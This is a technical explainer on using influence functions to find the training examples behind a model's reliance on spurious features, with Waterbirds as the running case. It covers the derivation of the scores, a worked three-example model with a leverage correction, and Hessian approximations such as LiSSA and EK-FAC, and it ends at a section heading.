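# Influence functions for finding the training examples behind a model's reliance on spurious features

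## Spurious features and the training examples behind them

An influence function is a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. One use in machine learning is to find the training examples that lead a model to rely on a spurious feature, which is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The usual illustration is a classifier that identifies birds by the background of the photograph.

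### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for this case by cutting birds out of one older collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

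The bird's own shape and plumage are the core feature, meaning the input feature that does determine the label. The background is the spurious feature. Class and background together divide the images into four groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
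| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

A group label is an annotation that identifies which of these groups an image belongs to, which can't be determined from the class label alone. The 240 training images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are minority examples, meaning that their backgrounds are not the usual ones for their class.

A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every minority example wrong. When Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so the rule would also average 95% on the test set. Because this average hides the errors on minority examples, they also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which would be zero for this rule.

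Waterbirds on land are the harder of the two minority groups to classify. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the probability of a label into three factors: the evidence from the core features, how much more often the attribute (here the background) occurs with that label than it does overall, and how common the label is. Water is the background of 26% of all training images but 95% of waterbird images, so a water background alone raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23% to 85%. A land background lowers it to under 2%. For a landbird on water, the background still leaves a 15% probability of the correct label. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the rarity of the class lower the probability of the correct label.

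Some of the original labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on "Corrected Waterbirds", a version with repaired labels. A few errors matter because waterbirds on land are a minority group of only 56 images, and a landbird in a forest that is mislabeled as a waterbird counts as one of them.

Sagawa and colleagues set up two other datasets in the same way, and both recur in this literature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is the person's gender. The imbalance is almost entirely in the blond class. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, but nearly equal numbers of dark-haired women and men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts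 it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. The smallest group contains 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs. In these, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

### What makes a feature spurious, and what reliance is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, treat a feature as spurious if it has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and they rely on domain experts to judge this. Dataset statistics cannot settle the question. For example, a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray may predict the patient's age well in one archive, but it has no clinical bearing on age. Other researchers study the same problem as shortcut learning, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility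 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities mostly cite only their own work.

A spurious feature can help a model. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, give a small example in linear regression. The core features are z₁ and z₂, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Among all the weights that fit this example exactly, training finds the ones with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model becomes 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With s, it becomes z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is close to 2, the model that uses s is more accurate, even though s adds no information to z₁ and z₂. A method can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious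 feature without raising accuracy, or raise accuracy without reducing reliance.

Reliance here means how much the model's output changes when the spurious feature is added to an input or removed from it. Adebayo and colleagues measure it on inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They add the feature and calculate the share of these inputs that the model then assigns to that class. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, calculate the share of test inputs for which adding the feature raises the predicted probability of that class by more than a set threshold. For Waterbirds, the equivalent is to keep the bird and replace the forest with a lake.

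Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect sign of reliance on a spurious feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) point out in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that, in tasks with many classes, a model can do badly on a group either because it follows the spurious feature or because it lacked the capacity or data to learn the core one. The second explanation may also apply to Waterbirds, where the smallest group has only 56 training images.

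### Loss, gradient, retraining and seed

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss on an example measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and is small when the model gives that label a high probability. The training loss is the average loss over all training examples, and training searches for parameters that make it small. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a short step against the gradient.

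A simplified Waterbirds model shows how each training example affects the weight on a spurious feature. Let b be +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, let g be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let the label y be +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The model computes w_b·b + w_g·g and converts the sum into a probability. This is logistic regression, and Koh and Liang (2017) give its gradient in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. A training step on one image changes the background weight w_g in proportion to p·y·g, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. The product y·g is +1 for the 4,555 majority images, which therefore raise w_g, and −1 for the 240 minority images, which lower it. An image that the model already fits well has a small p, so it barely changes the weight.

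Retraining means running the whole training procedure again from the start on a changed dataset. The result also depends on random choices, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. Two runs with different seeds usually produce different models even when the data are identical, so one can't tell from a single retrained model whether a change came from removing the example or from the seed. Averaging over several seeds makes it possible to separate the two. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, for example, measure reliance in five networks with different seeds.

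### The causal question

Which training examples, if someone removed them before retraining, would make the model rely less on the feature? Write D for the training set, S for the examples to remove, and R(D) for the reliance of a model trained on D, averaged over seeds. The effect of removing S is then

R(D without S) − R(D),

and the task is to find a set S, preferably a small one, for which this difference is strongly negative. When S is a single example, the difference is that example's leave-one-out effect. Other quantities can take the place of reliance. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) looks for the examples whose removal improves worst-group accuracy. A positive effect always means that removal raises the measured quantity, so the examples to look for have negative effects on reliance or on a group's loss, and positive effects on worst-group accuracy.

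The effect of removing a set of training examples is harder to measure than the effect of removing one, because leave-one-out effects need not add up. Removing one of two nearly identical photographs may change the model little, while removing both changes it a good deal. Measuring these effects by retraining is impractical even for a small dataset like Waterbirds, which would require 4,795 retrainings to test every image once and about 11.5 million to test every pair, before any repetition over seeds. Koh and Liang call retraining for each removed example "prohibitively slow" and instead estimate the effect, called an influence score, from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

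The set of training examples that cause a model to rely on a spurious feature differs from the set that contain the feature. In Waterbirds, 1,241 training images have a water background, but 184 of them show landbirds and so contradict the rule that water means waterbird. Deleting every image with water would also remove these counterexamples. Even among images that contain a spurious feature and fit the rule, Mulchandani and Kim attribute most of the reliance to a handful. Images without water matter too, because the model learns the other half of the rule, that forest means landbird, from thousands of images of landbirds in forests.

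A search for training examples that resemble a test input also doesn't show which examples made the model rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the model mistakes a gull in a bamboo forest for a landbird. The most similar training images may be other birds in bamboo forests, while much of the model's reliance on the background may come from gulls over the ocean, which look quite different. Koh and Liang note that a similarity score leaves out how badly the model fits the training example, which matters because examples with a high loss have more influence. It also leaves out how strongly the remaining examples resist the change that removing the example would cause.

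### How much the investigator knows

The question is easiest to answer when every training example has a group label, and it gets harder as annotation becomes scarcer. The training method of Sagawa and colleagues assumes that every example is labelled with its input, class and group, and it directly minimises the loss on the worst group. An investigator with group labels can compute the loss on any group and look for the training examples that raise it. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice.

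More often, only a small validation set has group labels. A validation set is data held back from training and used to choose settings, such as how long to train. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observe that many methods presented as working without group labels still need them to choose these settings, and Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, tune every method in their benchmark on group-labelled validation data. This tuning is easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in its validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. They warn that an ordinary validation set would share the skew of the training data. At the training proportions, 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single error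 would change the accuracy on that group by seven percentage points.

Sometimes there are no group labels, but someone suspects a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag. If a radiologist warns her about the tag, she can measure this reliance by pasting the tag onto X-rays that lack it and comparing the outputs. She still does not know which training images have the tag.

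In Adebayo and colleagues' example, nobody warns her. With no group labels and no suspicion, she cannot measure reliance because she does not know what to add or remove. She does have the class labels, and in this situation Yang, Zhang and colleagues use them to choose settings by worst-class accuracy. This works better on Waterbirds than one should expect elsewhere, because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced. On data with the training set's proportions, the background rule gets 95% of each class right, so worst-class accuracy would not reveal the problem. The same rule gets only half of each class right on the balanced validation set. The balance thus reveals part of the group information even to someone who never sees a group label, so results "without group labels" on this dataset deserve some suspicion.

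### Rare, faint and hard to see

Authors who call a spurious feature weak can mean different things. One is that the feature is rare, so few training examples have it. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri define a feature's frequency as the probability that an example drawn from the data has it. They cite a face recognition training set that contained an image of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier trained on it gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for all images with pink backgrounds. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are at the other extreme, since every image has one.

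A feature is faint if it is only a small signal in each input that has it, such as a few pixels in a corner or a slight change of contrast. Delzer and Bender use portraits that all have a watermark in the corner, bolder in most pictures of smiling people and more transparent in most of the others. The cue is the difference in transparency, which can be made as slight as one likes even though every portrait has the watermark. Mulchandani and Kim separately vary how many images have a feature and how much area it covers, and describe both as changes in the strength of the spurious signal. Comparing their results on "weaker" signals with other work therefore requires separating the results for rare features from those for faint ones.

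Whether a person can see the feature is a separate matter. Adebayo and colleagues count a blurred background as a non-visible signal, unlike a text tag or a pattern of stripes, even though blur alters a large part of the picture. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes models that predict a patient's race from scans in which human experts see no obvious sign of it. The pink background, by contrast, is rare but easy to see in the photograph.

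Mulchandani and Kim also call some of their datasets "unidentifiable", meaning that automatic sorting by how easily a model learns each image fails to separate images with the spurious feature from those without it. A person may still be able to see the feature. In one of these datasets, a tenth of the men in the training set wear glasses and none of the women do, and the glasses are easy to see. But even when a feature is visible, as with the legible hospital tag on the knee X-ray, an engineer may have no reason to think that the model uses it.

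## How an influence score is derived

### From robust statistics to machine learning

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual data points can't badly distort. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied what is essentially its first derivative, the rate at which the estimate changes when one value gets slightly more weight. For a mean, this rate is the value minus the mean, so one extreme value can move the mean by any amount. A median moves only by a limited amount, however extreme the value.

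Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead measured how far a regression's fitted coefficients move when each observation is left out in turn. In one example, a regression of total employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, the fit was worst for 1956, but leaving out 1951 or 1962 moved the coefficients further. A large error alone therefore does not make an observation influential. Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's derivative, which is defined on the underlying distribution, was a helpful foundation for such diagnostics.

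The version used in machine learning takes a derivative, as Hampel did, and uses it to estimate the effect of deleting a data point, the problem Cook studied. Statisticians also call this method the infinitesimal jackknife, which Jaeckel published in 1972. Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017. Their first test used 55,000 images of handwritten digits and a model with 7,840 parameters. Earlier statisticians had mostly used small datasets, such as 24 observations fitted with a ten-parameter model, and could often calculate the effects exactly.

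### The formula, step by step

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓₖ(θ) for the loss on training example k, and J(θ) for the sum of the losses on all training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise J. Retraining without example k would minimise J − ℓₖ instead. To get from one to the other gradually, take an amount of weight ε off the example and minimise

J(θ) − ε·ℓₖ(θ).

Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this objective. At ε = 0 they are the original parameters θ̂, and at ε = 1 they are the parameters of the model retrained without example k.

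The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε·∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

This step assumes that training has reached a true minimum. If training stopped early, ∇J is not zero at the final parameters, so the equation fails even at ε = 0. Further training would then move the parameters even if no training example were removed.

Because the equation holds for every ε, its left side does not change as ε grows, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero. At ε = 0 this gives

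H·θ′(0) − ∇ℓₖ(θ̂) = 0,

where θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as the first bit of weight comes off. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which says how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Multiplying H by a small shift in the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient of J. Taking weight off example k removes part of its pull on the parameters, and they shift until the gradients of the remaining terms balance again.

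Solving for the shift gives

θ′(0) = H⁻¹·∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

This step assumes that H has an inverse, H⁻¹. H has no inverse if the loss is completely flat in some direction, because the parameters can then move in that direction without changing the loss, and the equation does not determine where they end up. Koh and Liang rule this out by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single minimum, and that it curves upward in every direction at that minimum.

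The derivation also works under the weaker assumption in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which requires only a local minimum with an invertible Hessian. When the training examples' weights are close enough to their original values, there is exactly one minimum nearby, and the formula gives the direction in which it moves. Retraining from another seed might reach a different minimum, and the formula gives no information about that one.

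The next step extends the rate at ε = 0 in a straight line to ε = 1:

θ(1) − θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹·∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

The derivation assumes that removing the example is a small change. If the parameters don't change at a constant rate as the example's weight is reduced to zero, the linear estimate will differ from the parameters obtained by retraining without the example.

What matters in the end is usually some quantity calculated from the parameters, such as the loss on a test image or on a group. This is the query, written q(θ). By the chain rule, a small shift in the parameters changes q by the gradient of q times the shift, so the influence score is

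∇q(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

The ᵀ means the first gradient is written as a row, so the product is a single number. The right-hand factor measures how strongly the example's loss depends on each parameter, and the left-hand factor measures how much each parameter affects the result on the query. The inverse Hessian between them makes the parameter shift larger in directions where moving the parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

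Koh and Liang use a logistic regression that separates images of the digits 1 and 7 to show the effect of the inverse Hessian. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image of a 7 appears to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With it, many training 7s turn out to harm that prediction.

Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the networks' Hessians often have flat or downward-curving directions and that training rarely runs to convergence. Measuring how much this reduces the accuracy of influence scores requires retraining.

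### The sign of the score, and self-influence

Scores use the same sign convention as leave-one-out effects, so a positive score means that removing the example raises the query's value. If the query is a test loss, an example with a positive score therefore helps the model.

Not all published scores follow this convention. Koh and Liang calculate the effect of adding weight to an example, so their formula has a minus sign in front. They also average the training loss over n examples instead of summing it, and multiply by −1/n to estimate the effect of removal. Sindlinger and colleagues use the removal sign and mention the difference in a footnote. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as the quantity with the example minus the quantity without it, the opposite of the sign used here, but its formula for the shift in the parameters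 has the removal sign. Readers therefore have to check which subtraction produced a list of "most positive" examples before interpreting it.

If the query is the loss on the training example itself, the score is its self-influence,

∇ℓₖ(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ(θ̂),

which estimates how much worse the model would fit the example if it had not trained on it. When H curves upward in every direction, self-influence can't be negative. It needs no test set and no group labels. Koh and Liang used it to look for wrong labels in a collection of 4,147 training emails, after flipping the spam label on a random 10% of them. Checking the emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through them in order of training loss, or at random.

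### A model with three training examples

A model with two weights is small enough to compare every score with real retraining. Its output is

w₁·core + w₂·spurious,

and all three training examples have the label 1. The training loss is the sum of half the squared errors plus half the sum of the squared weights. The second part is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and it stays in place when an example is removed.

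In Waterbirds, the label 1 could mean "waterbird", with a spurious value of 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Example A = (2, 1) is then a clearly visible gull over the ocean. Example B = (0, 1) is a waterbird too far out on a lake to make out, so its core feature is unreadable. Example C = (2, −1), the minority example, is a clearly visible gull in a forest.

Raising the spurious input by one changes the output by w₂, whatever the core feature's value, so w₂ measures the model's reliance on the spurious feature and serves as the query.

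Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is the sum of one feature's squared values, plus 1 from the penalty. That gives 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 9 for the core feature and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the spurious one. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of the two features' products, 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. At the minimum, 9w₁ = 4 and 4w₂ = 1, so the weights are 4/9 and 1/4.

The gradient of an example's loss is its error, meaning the output minus the label, times its two features:

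| Example | Output | Error | Gradient (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 1.139 | +0.139 | (0.278, 0.139) |
| B = (0, 1) | 0.250 | −0.750 | (0, −0.750) |
| C = (2, −1) | 0.639 | −0.361 | (−0.722, 0.361) |

Because the Hessian is diagonal, multiplying by its inverse divides the first number of each gradient by 9 and the second by 4. For C, this gives an estimated shift of −0.080 in the core weight and +0.090 in the spurious weight. C's gradient is twice as large for the core weight, but the spurious weight moves slightly more because the loss curves less in that direction. The gradient of the query w₂ is (0, 1), so C's influence score is the shift in the spurious weight, +0.090.

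Retraining the model on the two remaining examples gives the real changes:

| Removed | Estimated change in w₂ | Real change in w₂ | w₂ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.035 | +0.114 | 0.364 |
| B | −0.188 | −0.250 | 0 |
| C | +0.090 | +0.295 | 0.545 |

The scores have the right signs and rank the examples correctly, from the one whose removal lowers reliance to the one whose removal raises it most. All three are too small in magnitude, by a factor of 1.3 for B and 3.3 for A and C.

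B causes the model to rely on the spurious feature. Its core feature is zero, so changing w₁ does not affect its error, and the model can fit it only by raising w₂. Without B, the spurious weight falls to exactly zero. C reduces the reliance, because a positive w₂ lowers the model's output on C and increases the error. Removing C more than doubles the reliance.

A has the same spurious value as B and the same label, yet it does not drive the reliance. The model's output for A is already above 1, so A pulls both weights down, and removing it lets both rise. Someone who searched for examples with the spurious feature would find A and B and have no way to tell them apart. Deleting only A would make the model rely more on the feature. The scores distinguish the two because they also take into account how the model fits each example. (They cover one removal at a time, and removing two of the three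 together needs its own calculation.)

Koh and Liang found a similar split in real data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data had 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, leaving three who were and one who was not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest score. Removing the training child who was not readmitted would raise the loss on the test child, while removing any of the other three would lower it. The model's weights did not single out the feature that marked a patient as a child, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights.

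### Leverage and the missing size

The scores in the three-example model are too small because the Hessian still includes the example being removed. Removing A also removes the curvature it contributed, so the remaining loss is flatter and the parameters move further than the formula predicts.

For this model the correction is exact and short. Let x be the example's two features and e its error, so that its gradient is e·x and its contribution to the Hessian is the matrix xxᵀ. The leverage of the example is

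h = xᵀ·H⁻¹·x,

which is large when the example's features are unlike those of the rest of the data. Write v for H⁻¹x, so that the influence estimate of the parameter shift is e·v. Multiplying v by the Hessian without the example gives

(H − xxᵀ)·v = x − x·h = (1 − h)·x.

Applying the inverse of that smaller Hessian to x therefore gives v/(1 − h). The shift is then e·v/(1 − h), which is the influence estimate divided by one minus the leverage.

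The leverages of A, B and C are 0.694, 0.250 and 0.694. Dividing each score by one minus the leverage (0.306, 0.750 and 0.306) gives the real change, which is +0.114 rather than +0.035 for A, −0.250 rather than −0.188 for B, and +0.295 rather than +0.090 for C.

By the same algebra, reducing A's weight by ε actually changes w₂ by 0.0347ε/(1 − 0.694ε). At ε = 0.1 the actual change is 0.0037 and the straight-line estimate is 0.0035. At ε = 0.5 the actual change is 0.027 and the estimate is 0.017. Most of the final gap between them comes from values of ε above 0.5.

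Leverage can also change which example looks most important. Removing C actually moves w₂ more than removing B does, but B has the larger score because the formula understates C's effect more. A search for examples whose removal lowers reliance would still pick B, since only B's score is negative. Self-influence scores can't be separated by sign in this way. The estimates are 0.141 for B, 0.091 for C and 0.013 for A, while the actual increases in loss are 0.219, 0.633 and 0.094. C, the minority example, ranks second by estimated self-influence even though its loss rises by far the most when it is removed, with the model's output for it falling from 0.64 to −0.18.

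Cook used the same divisor in 1977 to calculate the effect of deleting each observation after fitting the regression only once. His measure of influence combines the size of the error with the leverage, so it identified 1951 as the most influential year even though that year had neither the largest error nor the highest leverage.

In linear regression, the leverages of all examples add up to at most the number of parameters. Here the three leverages add up to 1.64. If a model with two weights were trained on the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, the average leverage would be below 0.0005 and the correction would hardly matter for most images. The correction becomes important when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

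Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the correction to logistic regression, where an example's leverage also includes the factor p(1 − p). Here p is the predicted probability, so an example the model classifies with near certainty has little leverage. In one experiment, they added a mislabeled test image to a training set of trucks and automobiles and estimated the effect of removing it. The plain score understated this effect, and the rescaled score came much closer. On a dataset of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, plain scores were accurate only when a strong penalty kept the weights small. A stronger penalty adds more to the diagonal of the Hessian, so each example accounts for a smaller share of the curvature.

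Dividing by one minus the leverage isn't exact in logistic regression, because the curvature also changes as the parameters move. It gives a single Newton step, the jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the remaining loss. If the loss is itself quadratic, as in the three-example model, the step gives the retrained parameters exactly. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse its error in logistic regression with n training examples and d normally distributed features, where n is much larger than d². When one randomly chosen example is removed, the average error of the Newton step is proportional to d/n², apart from logarithmic factors, and that of the plain influence estimate is proportional to d√d/n². Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows, but the plain estimate's error is larger by a factor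 of about √d, which would be 10 for a model with 100 features.

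## How influence is computed for deep networks

### Problems with the Hessian

The influence score of a training example is ∇q(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₖ(θ̂). Both gradients are easy to compute even for a large network, but the Hessian H has one row and one column for each parameter. Koh and Liang first tested the method on a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, whose Hessian has 61 million entries and takes up about 250 megabytes. The Hessian of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and would take up about 60 petabytes. With n training examples and p parameters, forming the matrix takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes another p³.

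The inverse may also not exist, or it may give misleading estimates. In a direction where the loss has curvature c, multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the gradient by c. This is impossible in flat directions, where c is zero, and these are common in networks with more parameters than the data can determine. In directions where the loss curves downward, c is negative, so dividing by it reverses the sign, and the estimated shift points away from where further training would move the parameters. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network for 500,000 steps, and its loss still did not curve upward in every direction. Another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12.

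### Damping

Damping adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which turns division by a curvature c into division by c + λ. If λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature, every divisor is positive and the inverse exists. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for the convolutional network. They averaged the loss over the training examples, so for a summed loss the equivalent value is 0.01 times the number of examples.

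Damping has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖² to the training loss, which grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. A damped score therefore estimates how the model would change under this penalty, which is absent when the model is retrained from scratch. Damping greatly reduces the contribution of directions with curvature far below λ and barely affects those with curvature far above it.

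In the model with three training examples, damping with λ = 4 changes the estimated shift in the core weight from removing the minority example C from −0.080 to −0.056. The estimated shift in the spurious weight falls further, from +0.090 to +0.045, because the curvature there is lower. With damping, the core weight therefore appears to move more than the spurious weight. Damping especially affects the estimates for faint features, because their small values add little curvature in a linear model.

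As λ grows, the damped inverse approaches the identity matrix divided by λ, and the score becomes proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that a small λ may leave the matrix without an inverse, while a large one removes most of the information about curvature.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

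The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and the other from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix, G, keeps only the first part. Dropping the second is equivalent to treating the outputs as linear functions of the parameters near their trained values. In linear and logistic regression, the outputs are linear in the weights, so G equals the Hessian.

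Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the model's outputs, so G has no negative curvature. G can still be flat in some directions, but G + λI, where I is the identity matrix, has an inverse for every positive λ. Most current methods use this damped matrix or an approximation to it.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain what a score based on G + λI estimates. In place of the training loss, consider the objective

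Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − ε·ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖².

Here Dᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i at the new outputs, minus a linear extrapolation of that loss from the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the outputs have not changed and normally grows as they move. At ε = 0 the trained parameters minimise this objective, even if training stopped early. The influence formula can therefore be derived as before, with G + λI in place of H. The minimum as a function of ε is called the proximal Bregman response function.

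The score thus estimates the small adjustment to an existing model when one example counts for less and the model stays close to its current parameters and outputs on the training data. Grosse and colleagues expect such a local estimate to miss large rearrangements of what a network has learned. For example, if removing some images would lead a new training run to learn the bird's shape early on instead of the background, the estimate could miss most of that change.

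### Iterative solvers

Methods that use an inverse Hessian first compute s = (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇q(θ̂) for the query and then take the dot product of s with each training example's gradient. In this order, each query needs only one multiplication by the inverse, however many training examples there are. The query can also be the average loss on a group, since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

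Iterative solvers use Hessian-vector products to find s without forming the matrix. The product H·v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and it takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The conjugate gradient method finds H⁻¹v by minimisation instead of inverting H. When H is positive definite, H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimises ½·tᵀHt − vᵀt. Each iteration improves t using one Hessian-vector product computed over the whole training set. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer often give a good approximation.

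LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, avoids passing over the whole training set at each iteration. It uses the geometric series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

which converges if the loss is scaled so that all curvatures lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (I − H̃)·r, where H̃ is the Hessian on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. After enough iterations r is close to H⁻¹v, apart from sampling noise, and averaging several runs of the algorithm reduces the noise. For a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, the same steps apply with G + λI in place of H.

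LiSSA converges slowly in directions of low curvature. If the curvature is 0.5 and v is 1, successive values of r are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but r reaches only 64 after a hundred iterations. Stopping early therefore shrinks the result in these directions, much as damping does.

Koh and Liang ran LiSSA for 5,000 iterations and averaged ten repeats. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the number of training images (55,000). A single repeat also identified the most influential images, but with more noise. LiSSA has to be rerun for every new query, which takes a lot of computation for large networks and long lists of queries.

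### Kronecker-factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces the large matrix with small ones that a computer can invert directly. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights. For one example, the gradient for these weights is a P × M matrix, in which each entry is the product of one input and the derivative of the loss with respect to one output.

K-FAC approximates G by ignoring curvature between weights in different layers, which splits G into one block per layer. It also assumes that the inputs and output derivatives within a layer vary independently. Two matrices then describe each block. A averages the products of pairs of inputs, and S averages the products of pairs of output derivatives. To multiply a layer's gradient matrix V by the inverse of its block, K-FAC computes S⁻¹·V·A⁻¹.

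A layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full block of G has 5.6 × 10¹² entries. A and S together have 10 million. Inverting A and S takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, but this only has to be done once for all queries.

K-FAC computes the output derivatives with labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the products of these gradients average to the Gauss-Newton matrix. Using the dataset's labels instead is an easy mistake, and it gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher matrix.

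EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, relaxes the assumption of independence. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate A and S from a sample of training examples.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Combined in pairs, they give MP directions in the layer's weight space.
3. Measure the curvature in each of these directions as the average squared size of the sampled gradients along it, instead of taking it from A and S.
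4. For each query, express its gradient in these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

The eigenvectors and curvatures take up M/P + P/M + 1 times as much memory as the layer's weights, or 5.25 times for the GPT-2 layer. Each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications. EK-FAC and LiSSA approximate the same quantity, and Grosse and colleagues found them about equally accurate, with EK-FAC orders of magnitude faster for several queries. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to reduce the number of iterations that a solver like LiSSA needs.

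Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They restricted it to the fully connected layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the rest as fixed. They set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. EK-FAC made the inverse quick to compute, so most of the remaining computation went to the training gradients, because computing one for every training text would take as much computation as the original training.

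They tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. Like a similarity search, this excludes influential examples that look nothing like the query. The other was to process hundreds of queries together, so that they computed each training gradient only once. To fit the queries in memory, they compressed each one, which barely changed the scores.

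A shortcut that takes less compute is to calculate influence only for the network's last layer and treat the layers below as frozen. For a classifier, this reduces the model to logistic regression on fixed features. The score leaves out any effect of a training example on those features, and Grosse and colleagues found that influence in their language models was spread about evenly across the layers.

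### Gradient similarity along the training run

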